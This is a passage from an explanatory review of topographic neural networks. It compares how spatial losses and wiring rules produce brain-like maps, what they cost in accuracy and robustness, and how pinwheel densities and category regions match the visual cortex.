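AlKhamissi and colleagues switched a spatial loss on and off in a much larger model, Topo-Omni. They started from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, an existing model that processes video, sound and text. Topo-Omni has one continuous sheet for all its layers, with regions for vision, sound and language, whereas Lu and colleagues gave each layer a separate sheet. AlKhamissi and colleagues trained the model further on 4,364 videos, using the original model's answers as target captions so that Topo-Omni would keep its abilities while its layout changed.

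The spatial loss compares responses instead of weights:

L(spatial) = ½ (1 − corr(r, d)).

Here r(i, j) is the correlation between the responses of units *i* and *j*, and d(i, j) is 1/(1 + the distance between them). The outer correlation is taken across pairs of units. The loss is low when nearby pairs respond most alike and distant pairs least alike. Using every pair would take too long, so each training step uses 100 randomly chosen neighbourhoods.

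As a control, AlKhamissi and colleagues trained the same model on the same videos without the spatial loss. They then looked for selective units in both models using contrasts from brain-scanning studies, such as faces versus objects and voices versus other sounds. The two models had about the same number of selective units, and the units' preferences were about equally strong. These units formed large clusters in Topo-Omni but were scattered in a salt-and-pepper pattern in the control.

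The researchers measured clustering with Moran's I, calculated separately within each group of adjoining selective units. Moran's I was higher in Topo-Omni for every contrast, but the difference was much smaller for language and reasoning than for vision and sound, where it was large. They attribute the smaller difference to having tested language and reasoning with text after training the sheet on video and sound.

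How the researchers processed the maps affects how large the clusters look. They first removed every unit that did not reach significance (p < 0.001, corrected for the number of units tested). In the contrast for reasoning about other people's thoughts, no units passed this threshold, so they relaxed it to 0.05. They then applied a blur four units wide at half its height, which turns even an isolated unit into a small patch.

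AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that the small clusters in the control's map for voices come mainly from this blur. Both models received the same blur, so it alone can't explain the difference between them. The absolute size of the clusters is less trustworthy, especially in the paper's main pictures of the sheet, where the blur is twice as wide.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also found smooth maps of position in the visual field on part of the sheet, again after blurring, but these had no clear pinwheels. In the brain, the representation of the visual field changes from one processing stage to the next, but they found no comparable increase in eccentricity (distance from the centre of gaze) in the model.

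Topo-Omni is weaker evidence than the All-TNN that maps need a spatial pressure during learning, because of how it forms its clusters. After each layer, an adjustable weight matrix *W* converts the layer's activity *h* into activity on the sheet, *Wh*. The model then multiplies *Wh* by the pseudo-inverse of *W* and passes the result to the rest of the network. If *W* can be inverted, this recovers *h*, so the later layers receive what they would have received without the sheet.

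So training could, in principle, satisfy the spatial loss by adjusting *W* alone, without changing anything the model had already learned. The result would resemble Doshi and Konkle's map of a finished network. It would also help explain why the maps didn't lower performance. On OmniBench, a test that combines images, sound and text, the model scored 43.8% with the spatial loss and 43.7% without it. Comparing the model with and without the spatial loss supports the claim that clusters need a spatial rule, but it doesn't show that the rule has to shape the features. In an All-TNN, the spatial loss does shape the features, because it acts directly on each detector's weights.

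The clustered units affect Topo-Omni's answers. When the researchers suppressed the most face-selective 10% of units in the vision region, the model could hardly identify faces, but its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects stayed largely intact. Pushing the face region's activity in the opposite direction made the model report faces in nearly all images. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that researchers can run similar experiments on networks without a map by selecting units according to their responses. These interventions are therefore evidence that the selective units matter, whatever their layout.

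### What can still emerge under a spatial loss

A spatial loss directly rewards similarity between neighbouring units, so it is debatable whether the resulting clusters are emergent. *Beyond topography* (2025) argues that they are not when the loss matches the similarity of units to the distance between them, as Topo-Omni's does, because localised clusters are then "mandated by successful training itself". The All-TNN loss specifies less, because it compares only immediate neighbours, but it still rewards smoothness. Finding that an All-TNN has a smoother map than its control therefore shows only that the network learned what it was trained to do.

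The loss doesn't specify the other features of the maps. It has no term for angles, faces or tools, and a sheet of identical units would satisfy it. The network develops edge detectors because edges are useful for recognising objects in photographs. The images also determine which parts of the sheet are varied and which are uniform, as the experiment with shifted photographs showed. In this sense the content of the map emerges, although the loss produces its smoothness.

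An earlier thesis from Radboud University, *Introducing Local Weight Autocorrelation in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), supports this division. It also used locally connected layers with a term that makes neighbouring weights similar, and likewise found smooth orientation maps in early layers and category-selective regions in later ones. The strength of selectivity for a category was proportional to the network's experience with it. The spatial term does not depend on category, so that effect must come from the training images. Lu and colleagues propose a related test of whether objects made more important during training come to occupy more of the sheet.

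Pinwheels are harder to classify. No term in the loss requires them, but they appear in many smooth maps that contain all the angles, even those made by blurring random preferences. Their presence in an All-TNN confirms that the map is smooth and varied, but it is little evidence about whether the network and the cortex formed their maps in the same way.

Lu and colleagues accept that their loss may not correspond to any mechanism in the brain. They suggest replacing it with something more biologically plausible, such as a limit on connection length or energy use. They also say a map could form before an animal sees anything, driven by waves of spontaneous activity that cross the retina early in development. The networks they trained needed both natural images and a preference for similar neighbours to form maps, but Lu and colleagues didn't test other sources of activity. They analysed only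 the first and last layers, partly because neuroscientists understand the middle stages of the visual system less well.

The spatial pressure can come from how a network's weights are generated instead of from a loss. Rechtorík (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks with Biologically Inspired Local Connectivity and Topographic Organization*, obtained smooth orientation maps without penalising dissimilar neighbours during training. A second network generated the weights of each connection from descriptions of the units and the offset between their positions. The maps were clearest when this second network was built from sine waves.

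His result is an exception to the claim that maps need a spatial loss, but it is consistent with the permutation argument because the units in his networks aren't interchangeable. Each unit's weights depend on its position. If the function that generates the weights changes gradually across the sheet, nearby units will have similar weights from the start, so the spatial rule is part of the architecture instead of the training objective.

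## How much of the map is written into the training rule

An All-TNN's maps are smooth largely because its loss rewards similarity between neighboring units. Other researchers have produced maps with quite different training rules, some of which specify more of the result in advance than others. Face patches that form without a similarity term in the rule are better evidence of how such maps could arise in a brain.

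### A penalty on long connections

Long connections take up space and energy in a brain, so one type of training rule penalises them. Robert Jacobs and Michael Jordan tried this in small networks in 1992. *A connectivity-constrained computational account of topographic organization in primate high-level visual cortex* (Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut, 2022) applied it to a model of IT cortex. The model's three layers are each arranged on a 32 by 32 grid and receive features from a pretrained ResNet-50. They learned to recognise 100 people, 100 kinds of object and 100 kinds of scene.

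The penalty is

L(wiring) = Σ D(i, j)² · w(i, j)² / (1 + w(i, j)²),

where D(i, j) is the distance between two connected units and w(i, j) is the weight of their connection. Doubling the length of a connection quadruples its cost. Strengthening it adds less and less, because the fraction never exceeds 1.

On its own, this penalty produced only weak maps, because neighbouring units can have short connections and still respond differently. Suppose two neighbours both take input from nearby units A and B, one with weights of +1 and −1 and the other with −1 and +1. When A is more active than B, only the first neighbour becomes active. The formula squares the weights, so the penalty would be the same if all four were +1 and the two neighbours responded identically.

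Maps became strong when Blauch and colleagues allowed only positive weights between layers. This is realistic, since most connections between cortical areas come from excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more active. The restriction rules out the opposite weights in the example, so units with overlapping inputs tend to respond together. The researchers compared seven versions of the model. Maps were of intermediate strength in versions where excitatory and inhibitory units were separate but both could send signals to the next layer. Learned connections within a layer improved accuracy but weren't necessary for a map.

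Something also has to stop all the units from becoming alike, and the researchers think layer normalisation is partly responsible. It rescales a layer's activity to a standard mean and spread, so some units can be highly active only if others are less so. Without it, most versions were too unstable to train, and the rest had weaker maps.

The training rule specifies short, positive connections and some competition. It doesn't specify how similar neighbours should be, but the model developed clusters for faces, objects and scenes. Units farther apart were less correlated, even when the researchers showed the model only objects. Clusters for the same category appeared in corresponding places in successive layers, because the penalty also applies to connections between layers.

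Of the rules in this section, this one provides the best evidence that maps can arise as a by-product. However, much of the effect comes from restricting weights to positive values, which almost directly favours similarity between neighbouring units. The researchers also chose the penalty strength that gave each version its strongest map, so the comparison is between the versions' best results.

To test whether the clusters were separate modules, Blauch and colleagues silenced 20% of the units in the last layer. A circular lesion centred on the face cluster impaired face recognition most, but it also impaired object and scene recognition. Lesions to the other clusters had similar effects. Because the circles could have included units from outside the clusters, the researchers also silenced the 20% of units most selective for each domain, wherever they lay. The damage again extended to the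 other domains, so the clusters are specialised but also contribute to recognition outside their own domains.

### Similarity that falls with distance

Other rules use a proxy for wiring length. Lee and DiCarlo (2019), in *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography*, reasoned that neurons with similar responses should lie close together to keep wiring short. They gave the units in one layer of AlexNet random positions on a sheet. They fitted a curve to recordings from macaque IT cortex to describe how the correlation between neurons falls with distance, and penalised the network for departing from that curve. They trained ten networks from different starting weights and report that face-selective units formed clusters.

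Lee and colleagues published a fuller version in 2020. Keller, Gao and Welling (2021), in *Modeling Category-Selective Cortical Regions with Topographic Variational Autoencoders*, rebuilt it for comparison with their own model, using the loss

L(spatial) = Σ |C(i, j) − 1/(D(i, j) + 1)|,

where C(i, j) is the correlation between two units' responses and D(i, j) is their distance in millimetres. Direct neighbours on their sheet are 0.16 millimetres apart, so their target correlation is 0.86. For units 1 millimetre apart the target is 0.5, and at 9 millimetres it is 0.1.

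Blauch and colleagues object that this approach imposes an organisation measured in the brain instead of deriving it from principles such as short wiring. Because the loss rewards a decline in correlation with distance, that decline is not a finding. The clustering is not much of a finding either, since units that respond strongly to faces and weakly to everything else have correlated responses, and the loss pushes correlated units together. The loss does not specify whether face units form at all, how many there are, or which other units surround them.

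In 2024, Margalit and colleagues extended the approach to all the layers of a ResNet-18, in a model also called TDANN. Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues trained such models in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025). The spatial loss they describe for each layer is the one AlKhamissi and colleagues used for Topo-Omni, apart from a factor of ½. It is low when the correlation between two units' responses falls with the distance d between them, in line with 1/(d + 1). The task loss is SimCLR. According to Truong and Hasson, Margalit and colleagues used a pretrained model's responses to choose each unit's position, then kept the positions fixed during training.

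The newer loss is less strict than the older one because it sets no target correlation for each distance. Suppose pairs of units at distances d of 1, 3 and 9 have correlations of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.14. The older loss would penalise the first two pairs, whose targets are 0.5 and 0.25. The newer loss would be zero, because the correlations are an exact linear function of 1/(d + 1). The newer loss also compares only pairs within small sampled neighbourhoods, so units on opposite sides of the sheet may never be compared directly.

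A loss of this kind makes a map likely but doesn't determine what is on it. *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* tested TDANNs trained from five seeds. The networks reproduced the division between animate and inanimate things on the underside of the brain, but not the gradient on the side of the brain, which depends on the actions associated with objects.

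### Shared variation and lateral connections

Keller and colleagues wanted a map to follow from a general principle of efficient coding. A variational autoencoder is a network that turns an image into a list of hidden variables and then reconstructs the image from them. Normally, the model assumes that these variables are independent. In the topographic version, neighbours share a scale:

t(i) = (z(i) − μ) / √(Σ u(j)),

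where t(i) is the activity of unit *i*, the network computes z and u from the image, and μ is a learned constant. The sum runs over a neighbourhood of 25 by 25 units. When the sum is small, all the units around that point tend to have large values, positive or negative. The rule therefore makes neighbours strongly active at the same times, without directly requiring them to have the same preferences.

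The researchers trained a sheet of 64 by 64 such units, without labels, on features that a trained AlexNet extracted from ImageNet images and a collection of face photographs. The sheet developed clusters for faces, bodies and places. The correlation between units fell with distance much as it did in the rebuilt TDANN, although no term in the loss required this.

The fall in correlation may be less surprising than it looks. Training started with μ at 40, whereas an autoencoder of this kind usually keeps z close to zero. If μ stays large, t(i) is roughly −μ divided by the shared scale. The neighbourhoods of direct neighbours have 600 of 625 positions in common, so their scales are nearly the same and their values of t would be correlated whatever z is. Consistent with this, changing the neighbourhood size changed the curve considerably.

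The rule did affect specialisation. An ordinary variational autoencoder trained on the same features had far fewer selective units, and most of its units were active for every image. Keller and colleagues acknowledge that the AlexNet features may already have contained some of the category structure, so it is unclear how much of it their model learned.

Qian, Dehghani and colleagues used lateral connections, which link units within the same layer, in *Local lateral connectivity is sufficient for replicating cortex-like topographical organization* (2024). Truong and Hasson describe the method as blending neighbouring channels of a convolutional network. The title's claim of sufficiency is reasonable in that local connections alone can break the symmetry between channels. But blending by itself makes neighbouring channels more alike, so their similarity is largely built into the method. Which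 features they share still depends on training.

### Copying the most useful channel

Dehghani and colleagues adapted the self-organising map so that it runs while a network is learning. After each ordinary training step, their method picks one channel in each layer as the winner and pulls the others towards it:

w(i) ← w(i) + α · exp(−d²/2σ²) · (w(c) − w(i)),

where w(i) holds the weights of channel *i* and w(c) holds those of the winner. The other symbols mean the same as in Kohonen's algorithm, but channels here move towards the winner's weights instead of the input.

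The researchers compared two ways to choose the winner. One picks the channel with the highest average activity, which is closer to Kohonen's method. The other, which they call credit-based, picks the channel with the largest gradient. The gradient measures how much a small change in the weights would change the network's error, so this method favours channels that matter for the task at that moment.

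The two versions have the same neighbourhood rule and settings, but they learned different features. Most first-layer channels detected blobs of colour when winners were chosen by activity, and edges at various angles when winners were chosen by credit. The researchers think that choosing by activity favours patterns common in photographs over patterns that help to recognise objects.

Activity-based selection also kept picking the same few winners, so copies of a few patterns spread over the sheet. This made some of its early maps smoother than the credit-based ones. A high smoothness score can therefore mean that a layer has learned few distinct patterns.

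To see whether the map interfered with recognition, Dehghani and colleagues measured the network's error just before and after the map updates. Activity-based updates consistently made recognition worse, while credit-based updates interfered with it much less. The spatial part of the rule can't explain the difference, since it was the same in both versions.

### Comparing a sheet with its blurred copy

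Deb and colleagues based their rule, TopoLoss, on the idea of removing fine detail. Each channel has a list of weights and a position on the sheet. If one takes the same entry from every channel's list, the values form a picture the size of the sheet. TopoLoss blurs each of these pictures by shrinking it to a third of its height and width and then enlarging it again. The loss compares the pictures before and after:

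L(topo) = −(1/N) Σ C(k) · C′(k) / (‖C(k)‖ ‖C′(k)‖),

where C(k) is the picture for entry *k*, C′(k) is its blurred copy, and N is the number of pictures. Each term in the sum is the cosine similarity between the two. The total training loss is L(task) + τ · L(topo), with τ setting the strength.

Suppose a picture is a single row of six values and the blur replaces each block of three with its average. The row 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 doesn't change, so its cosine similarity to the blurred version is 1. The row 3, 0, 3, 0, 3, 0 becomes 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, and the similarity is about 0.75. Training favours the first row. Making all the weights smaller wouldn't raise the similarity, because cosine similarity ignores size.

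Like the All-TNN's loss, TopoLoss thus requires weights to change gradually across the sheet, but it works on blocks rather than pairs of immediate neighbours. It has no term for responses or categories. Deb and colleagues used it in ResNets, a vision transformer and language models, and found category clusters in the vision networks.

### Weights or activity: the same network under different rules

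The methods above differ in their networks, tasks and strength, so it is hard to tell which part of a training rule matters. In a study also titled *Beyond topography*, Truong and Hasson changed only the rule.

The researchers used two small convolutional networks, one trained to read handwritten digits (MNIST) and the other to classify small colour photographs into ten categories (CIFAR-10). In both networks, the last layer before the output has 121 units. They arranged these units on an 11-by-11 sheet and applied one of two local rules, each of which compares a unit only with its immediate neighbours (up to eight).

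- The weight rule penalises the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the incoming weights of neighbours.
- The activity rule penalises 1 − r, where r is the correlation between neighbours' responses to a batch of images.

For each dataset, they trained ten networks with each rule at each of six strengths, from 0.1 to 3, and ten control networks with no spatial loss.

The weight rule produced smooth maps, even at its lowest strength. Moran's I, calculated on the layer's activity for each image, was consistently positive and rose with the rule's strength, but was near zero in the controls. Under the activity rule it was negative, so the activity of neighbouring units tended to differ more than expected by chance. The researchers describe a striped pattern.

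Truong and Hasson explain that training resulted in a shortcut. Some pairs of units became almost identical and the others were left unrelated, instead of every unit becoming somewhat similar to all its neighbours. At the highest strength of the activity rule, 21% of all pairs had a correlation near 1, and another large group had correlations near zero.

The shortcut must involve more than pairs of neighbours. The sheet has 7,260 possible pairs of units, and the 21% that are near-identical come to about 1,500. Only 420 pairs are neighbours, so most of the near-identical pairs weren't next to each other. A single group of copies would need about 56 units, nearly half the sheet, to produce that many pairs. Stripes made of a few large groups of copies would also fit these numbers.

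At the highest strength, the weight rule also made 12% of unit pairs near-identical for MNIST and 19% for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 share is almost as high as under the activity rule. Near-identical units therefore don't prevent a smooth map, as long as they lie together and similarity declines gradually around them.

Part of the contrast could come from how the researchers measured smoothness. Correlation ignores a unit's average level of activity. If one unit responds to three images with 1, 2 and 3, and its neighbour with 11, 12 and 13, their correlation is perfect. But the neighbour is far more active on every image, which lowers Moran's I. The activity rule doesn't penalise such differences in level, whereas the weight rule discourages them.

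This can't be the whole explanation, because the weight rule also made neighbours' responses more strongly correlated than the activity rule did at every strength, even though that correlation is what the activity rule targets. At low strengths, the activity rule made neighbours' responses less correlated than in the controls. Similar weights lead to similar responses here because all 121 units receive the same inputs.

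The researchers also measured the distance between units with correlated responses. On MNIST, pairs with a correlation above 0.3 were on average at most 5.57 grid steps apart under the activity rule, and 5.58 when the researchers placed the control units at random. The weight rule gave much shorter distances, which were shortest at strengths of 0.3 or 0.5 and grew again at higher strengths. A very strong rule makes large parts of the sheet alike, so even distant units respond together.

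**A rule for the whole sheet.** For comparison, Truong and Hasson also trained MNIST networks with a loss from Poli and colleagues, which compares every pair of units:

L(spatial) = (1 / (N(N − 1))) Σ (S(i, j) − 1/(d(i, j) + 1))²,

where S(i, j) is the cosine similarity between two units' activity, d(i, j) is their distance in grid steps, and N is the number of units. The target similarity is 0.5 for direct neighbours and about 0.07 for opposite corners. This rule did produce local clusters, even though it uses activity rather than weights.

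The global rule penalises similar units that lie far apart. Under either local rule, a network could have three separate face clusters without extra penalty. Under the global rule, units in different clusters would be too similar for their distance, so training pushes them into one place. The activity rule may therefore have failed because it rewards similar activity only between immediate neighbours, and other rules based on activity might still produce maps.

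The losses for TDANN and Topo-Omni lie between these cases. Truong and Hasson count TDANN's loss as global, but Mehrer and colleagues describe it as comparing units only within sampled neighbourhoods. Within each neighbourhood, similarity must still decline with distance, so identical pairs surrounded by unrelated units wouldn't satisfy the loss.

The rules also changed what units detect. The researchers counted how many times each unit's response rose and fell during one full turn of the wedge. Two cycles indicate that a unit prefers an orientation, and four indicate that it responds to a symmetrical pattern such as a cross. In the digit networks, the weight rule raised the share of units with four cycles from about 20% in the controls to over 30%, and lowered the share with two cycles from over 50% to around 40%.

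The digit networks also differed when tested with rings of different sizes. The weight rule produced more units whose responses grew stronger towards the edge of the image, while the activity rule produced more that favoured the centre. Both local rules were used with the same images and task, so the spatial rule influences which features the units learn as well as how they are arranged.

These results come from small networks with one topographic layer. Equal settings for the two rules also don't mean that both constrain the network equally, because one loss measures distances between weights and the other measures correlations. A fairer test would repeat the comparison in a deeper network, with each rule set to lower accuracy by the same amount.

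### The cost in accuracy

A spatial rule restricts what a network can learn, so it often lowers accuracy. Published losses range from almost nothing to 41%, but the studies use different baselines.

| Rule | Reported by | Comparison | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDANN | Dehghani and colleagues | Ordinary ResNet-18 | 26% drop |
| TDANN | Deb and colleagues | SimCLR network without the spatial loss | 6% drop |
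| Activity-based self-organising map | Dehghani and colleagues | Ordinary ResNet-18 | 27% drop |
| Credit-based self-organising map | Dehghani and colleagues | Ordinary ResNet-18 | 11% drop |
| TopoLoss, in eight places | Deb and colleagues | Network trained with labels, without TopoLoss | 3% drop |
| TopoLoss, τ = 50 | Deb and colleagues | Network trained with labels, without TopoLoss | 25% drop |
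| Lateral connections | Deb and colleagues | Its own baseline | 41% drop |
| Rebuilt 2020 TDANN | Keller and colleagues | Same AlexNet without the spatial loss | 45.5% to 40.5% correct |
| Local weight rule | Truong and Hasson | Same CIFAR-10 network without the rule | 78% to 74–77% correct |
| Local activity rule | Truong and Hasson | Same CIFAR-10 network without the rule | 78% to 77–78% correct |

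The two figures for TDANN differ mainly because they use different baselines. TDANN learns without labels, and such networks usually classify ImageNet photographs less accurately than networks trained with labels, whether or not they have a map. Dehghani and colleagues compare it with an ordinary ResNet-18, so their 26% seems to include the accuracy lost by training without labels. Deb and colleagues compare each topographic network with a version trained in the same way but without a map. If both figures were relative drops for the same TDANN, the spatial loss would account for 6% and the missing labels for about 21% (0.94 × 0.79 ≈ 0.74).

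The smaller figure is therefore the better estimate of how much TDANN's map reduces performance. This doesn't show that TopoLoss is twice as efficient, because a spatial loss may interfere more with SimCLR than with training on labels. Training networks with each spatial loss on the same task would settle this.

The percentages may also be in different units. A fall from 70% to 63% correct is a drop of 7 percentage points but a relative drop of 10%. Dehghani and colleagues say that earlier topographic models had relative drops of 15% to 37%, whereas Deb and colleagues write only "drop", without specifying which kind.

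The strength of the map affects accuracy at least as much as the choice of rule. The 3% accuracy loss for TopoLoss comes from a network that Deb and colleagues trained for the comparison, with TopoLoss applied in the same eight places as TDANN's spatial loss. At the highest strength setting, TopoLoss reduced accuracy by 25%. A fair ranking would compare methods at equal smoothness, as Deb and colleagues do when they plot accuracy against smoothness. The 11% loss for credit-based maps can't be placed on that plot because Dehghani and colleagues define smoothness differently.

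In the wiring model, the penalty barely reduced accuracy. According to Blauch and colleagues' fitted line, making the penalty ten times stronger lowered accuracy by less than half a percent of its value, while the wiring cost fell to about a seventeenth. But the penalty applied only to the last few layers. The ResNet-50 beneath them had learned its features without any spatial rule, so the network already had most of the features it needed.

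Weak rules may even improve accuracy. Truong and Hasson found that networks trained with the weight rule at its lowest strength were slightly more accurate on MNIST than the controls. But MNIST is an easy task, and the controls already read about 97% of digits correctly.

Keller and colleagues found that the topographic autoencoder predicted its data less well than the ordinary one after the same amount of training. It scored 3.6 bits per dimension (lower is better), and the ordinary one scored 3.4.

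### Effective dimensionality

Spatial rules also tend to make a layer's activity simpler. The usual measure is effective dimensionality,

ED = (Σ λ(k))² / Σ λ(k)²,

where λ(k) is the variance of the activity along its *k*th principal component. If four components have equal variance, the effective dimensionality is 4. If their variances are 9, 1, 1 and 1, it is 144/84, or about 1.7, because most of the activity varies in one direction.

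Reordering the units doesn't change these variances, so a spatial rule that lowers the effective dimensionality during training has changed what the units compute as well as where they lie.

Truong and Hasson found that effective dimensionality fell as either local rule became stronger, and fell faster under the weight rule. At the lowest strength, dimensionality was higher than in the controls, so a weak rule doesn't necessarily simplify activity. The activity rule lowered dimensionality without producing a smooth map.

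Another possible explanation, raised by Qian and colleagues, is that topographic networks have simpler activity because they perform worse. Deb and colleagues tested this in ResNets and language models with different strengths of TopoLoss. Effective dimensionality correlated significantly with smoothness but not with performance, and the two correlations differed significantly. They conclude that topography reduces dimensionality.

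The evidence for that conclusion is fairly limited. The analysis combined ResNet-18s with ResNet-50s, which are more accurate for reasons unrelated to maps, and combining them could hide a link between accuracy and dimensionality within each architecture. Smoothness, as Deb and colleagues define it, also depends on correlations between nearby units, and correlated units span fewer independent directions almost by definition. A better control would be an ordinary ResNet-18 stopped early in training, when its accuracy matches the topographic one's.

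### Pruning and shrinking

Pruning makes a trained network smaller by removing weights. When Deb and colleagues set the smallest weights to zero, networks trained with TopoLoss lost less performance than ordinary ones at the same level of pruning, in both ResNets and the language model GPT-Neo. Blauch and colleagues kept only the strongest 1% of connections in the topographic part of their main model, with minimal loss of accuracy.

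Deb and colleagues also shrank the sheets, much as one would shrink a photograph. Reducing the topographic layers of GPT-Neo by 80% cut the whole model from 125.6 million weights to 102.3 million. Performance fell little, especially in models with a strong map. In convolutional networks, the same procedure reduced performance to zero.

TopoLoss shrinks each picture of the weights, enlarges it again, and penalizes the change, so tolerance to shrinking is close to what it trains for. Tolerance to pruning is more informative, because TopoLoss doesn't reward small weights or a network's ability to work without them.

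### Robustness to noise

In the first of two kinds of damage test, Truong and Hasson added random noise to the weights between the topographic layer and the output, repeating each test 100 times. In the digit networks, accuracy fell by 5% to 10% under the weight rule and by 10% to 20% under the activity rule. For CIFAR-10, the drop was about twice as large under the activity rule as under the weight rule. Networks with the weight rule also did better than the controls.

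Redundancy could explain this, because when several units respond alike, independent errors in their outgoing weights partly cancel out. The size of the weights could also matter. Training can lower the weight rule's loss by shrinking the weights into the topographic layer, and the network could compensate with larger weights out of it, so noise of a fixed size in those outgoing weights would do less harm. Scaling the noise to each network's weights would separate the two explanations.

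The other test added noise to the images: random changes to every pixel, smoother noise with more large-scale variation, or scattered black and white pixels. The weight rule generally did better than the activity rule on digits, but on CIFAR-10 only when there was a lot of noise. It matched or exceeded ordinary networks only at its highest strength. These results are relative to each network's accuracy on clean images, which is lowest at that strength.

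## How closely the maps match the cortex and repeat across networks

Most spatial rules reward similarity between neighbours, so a smooth map mostly shows that training worked. Researchers judge whether a map is brain-like by details that the rule doesn't specify, such as how many pinwheels the map has or where its face region lies.

### Pinwheel density as a test

No two animals have the same orientation map, so a simulation can't be compared with a single correct one. *Self-organization and the selection of pinwheel density in visual cortical development* (2008) uses pinwheel density for the comparison instead. *Universality in the Evolution of Orientation Columns in the Visual Cortex* (Kaschube, Schnabel and colleagues, 2010) compared ferrets, tree shrews and galagos (small nocturnal primates). These species have evolved separately for more than 65 million years, yet their maps follow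 a common design, with an average pinwheel density within about 2% of π.

Schottdorf, Keil and colleagues (2015), in *Random Wiring, Ganglion Cell Mosaics, and the Functional Architecture*, added cats and turned the measurements into a benchmark. A model fails if its pinwheel density falls outside the range 2.93 to 3.42, because it then matches none of the species they measured. If all the species share one design, the range narrows to 3.09 to 3.19. However, Jung and colleagues found a lower average of 2.62 in wallabies, which also have pinwheels.

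Pinwheel density is a stricter test than smoothness. A map of parallel stripes can be very smooth but have no pinwheels. Stretching a map makes neighbouring units more alike, and so makes the map smoother, but it doesn't change the pinwheel density.

Some smooth maps with pinwheels fail the test too. Schottdorf and colleagues studied the idea that orientation maps come from random wiring between the eye and V1. In this model, each V1 neuron gets its strongest input from a nearby pair of retinal cells, one responding to light and the other to dark. The direction of the line between them determines the neuron's preferred angle. If the retinal cells form perfect hexagonal grids, the map has 3.46 pinwheels per squared period. They made the grids irregular in various ways, but no setting reproduced the layout of real maps.

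The difference between 3.14 and 3.46 is only about 10%, and measuring the period 5% too long could produce it. A density of π also doesn't prove that a map is cortex-like. In a mathematical study of random maps, Afgoustidis links the value to a symmetry in which the map's statistics are the same at every position and in every direction. Researchers therefore also measure the distances between pinwheels and how much the density varies across the map. According to *Coordinated Optimization of Visual Cortical Maps (I) Symmetry-based Analysis*, many models differ from the cortex on these measures because their pinwheels cancel each other out or settle into a regular grid.

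### A small model of V1

The simulated V1 in *Emergent Orientation Maps* comes close to the values measured in animals. Wang and colleagues built it from 4,900 excitatory and 1,225 inhibitory spiking neurons. Each excitatory neuron receives input from a 16-by-16-pixel window of an image. The researchers made the set of 160 images by rotating and flipping 20 photographs. The model learns by Hebbian rules, which strengthen a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together.

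| Map | Pinwheels per squared period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Tree shrew | 3.08 | Schottdorf and colleagues |
| Galago | 3.12 | Schottdorf and colleagues |
| Ferret | 3.14 | Schottdorf and colleagues |
| Cat | 3.24 | Schottdorf and colleagues |
| Ferret raised in the dark | 3.30 | Schottdorf and colleagues |
| Wallaby | 2.62 | Jung and colleagues |
| Macaque | 3.33 | Wang and colleagues |
| Spiking model of V1 | 3.18 | Wang and colleagues |
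| Earlier spiking model | 2.94 | Wang and colleagues |
| Random wiring, hexagonal grids | 3.46 | Schottdorf and colleagues |

Pinwheel spacing is also similar, with the distance from a pinwheel to its nearest neighbour averaging 0.33 of a period in the model and 0.32 in macaques.

The averages make the match look more precise than it is. The model's density has a standard deviation of 0.40, which is larger than the difference between π and the random-wiring value, so one simulated map isn't enough to distinguish the two. The macaque figure is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the same paper, Wang and colleagues list 8 pinwheels per square millimetre for macaques. With their period of 0.76 millimetres, that would be 4.6 per squared period instead of 3.3.

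The model forms pinwheels only when the windows of neighbouring neurons overlap enough. With an overlap of 9 pixels out of 16 it developed a salt-and-pepper map, and with 10 or more it developed pinwheels. The researchers think this explains why macaques have pinwheels and mice don't. But *Visual Pinwheel Centers Act as Geometric Saliency Detectors*, by Zhong, Huang and colleagues, uses the same model and estimates the real overlap at 97% in mice and 99.98% in macaques. Even the mouse figure is higher than the 94% at which the model forms its largest clusters. The model is therefore right that the species with more overlap has pinwheels, but it forms them at overlaps below that of mice, which have none.

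Small models like this one are very different from deep networks trained on a task. The spiking model has a single sheet and doesn't have to recognise anything. Wang and colleagues also set the range of its starting connections from measurements of real neurons, so the effect of distance on those connections is built in. An All-TNN forms its map while learning detectors that its later layers can use to name objects. The spiking model shows that local learning can produce a realistic number of pinwheels, but a network trained on a task might not produce the same number.

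### Maps of motion direction

*Self-organized MT Direction Maps Emerge from Spatiotemporal Contrastive Optimization* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a pinwheel density for a deep network's map of motion direction rather than orientation. They modelled the middle temporal area (MT), where most neurons respond best to movement in one direction. Neighbouring neurons there prefer similar directions, and pinwheels cover all 360 degrees.

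The researchers trained a version of ResNet-18 on videos of human actions. In this self-supervised task, the network had to produce similar outputs for two clips from the same video and different outputs for clips from different videos. They added the spatial loss that AlKhamissi and colleagues used for Topo-Omni. After training, they showed the network gratings drifting in 16 directions.

In the layer that stood for MT, about 72% of units were strongly direction-selective, compared with about 80% of neurons in macaques. The median circular variance was 0.73, versus 0.72 in macaques. Gu and colleagues also report a match in tuning width (93 degrees versus 91), but they calculated the width from the circular variance, so this isn't independent evidence.

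The match in pinwheel density is weaker. A patch of 4 square millimetres on the simulated sheet had 24 pinwheels, or 6 per square millimetre, compared with a biological baseline of 4.9. The researchers estimated that baseline by assuming that MT has π pinwheels per squared period, as V1 does in several species, and using a period of 0.8 millimetres from owl monkeys. If the network's map had the same period, it would have 3.8 pinwheels per squared period, well above the range for V1. If its period were 0.72 millimetres, it would have π. Measuring the period of the network's map would show which value is closer.

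The map also depends on the strength of the spatial loss. It was fragmented without the loss and again at a strength of 1.25, and uniform at 2.5. The comparison with macaques uses a strength of 0.5, where the pinwheel count was at a low point and closest to the baseline.

Gu and colleagues describe the map as emerging spontaneously, but they arranged the units on the sheet before the final training. They first trained the network without a spatial loss and moved units with correlated responses closer together. Then they fixed the positions, reset all the weights and trained again with the spatial loss. Units in the same channel share a detector, so they will prefer roughly the same direction whatever they learn the second time. If the rearrangement put many of them side by side, some of the map's smoothness was there before the second training began. Without the spatial loss, the map was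 fragmented, which suggests that the positions alone weren't enough to make it smooth.

### Where the face and scene regions lie

Category regions sit in consistent places across human brains, whereas the pinwheels in an orientation map can be anywhere. On the underside of the brain, the face region lies towards the outer side and the scene region towards the middle. A model that forms its face cluster in a different place each time it is trained leaves this consistency unexplained.

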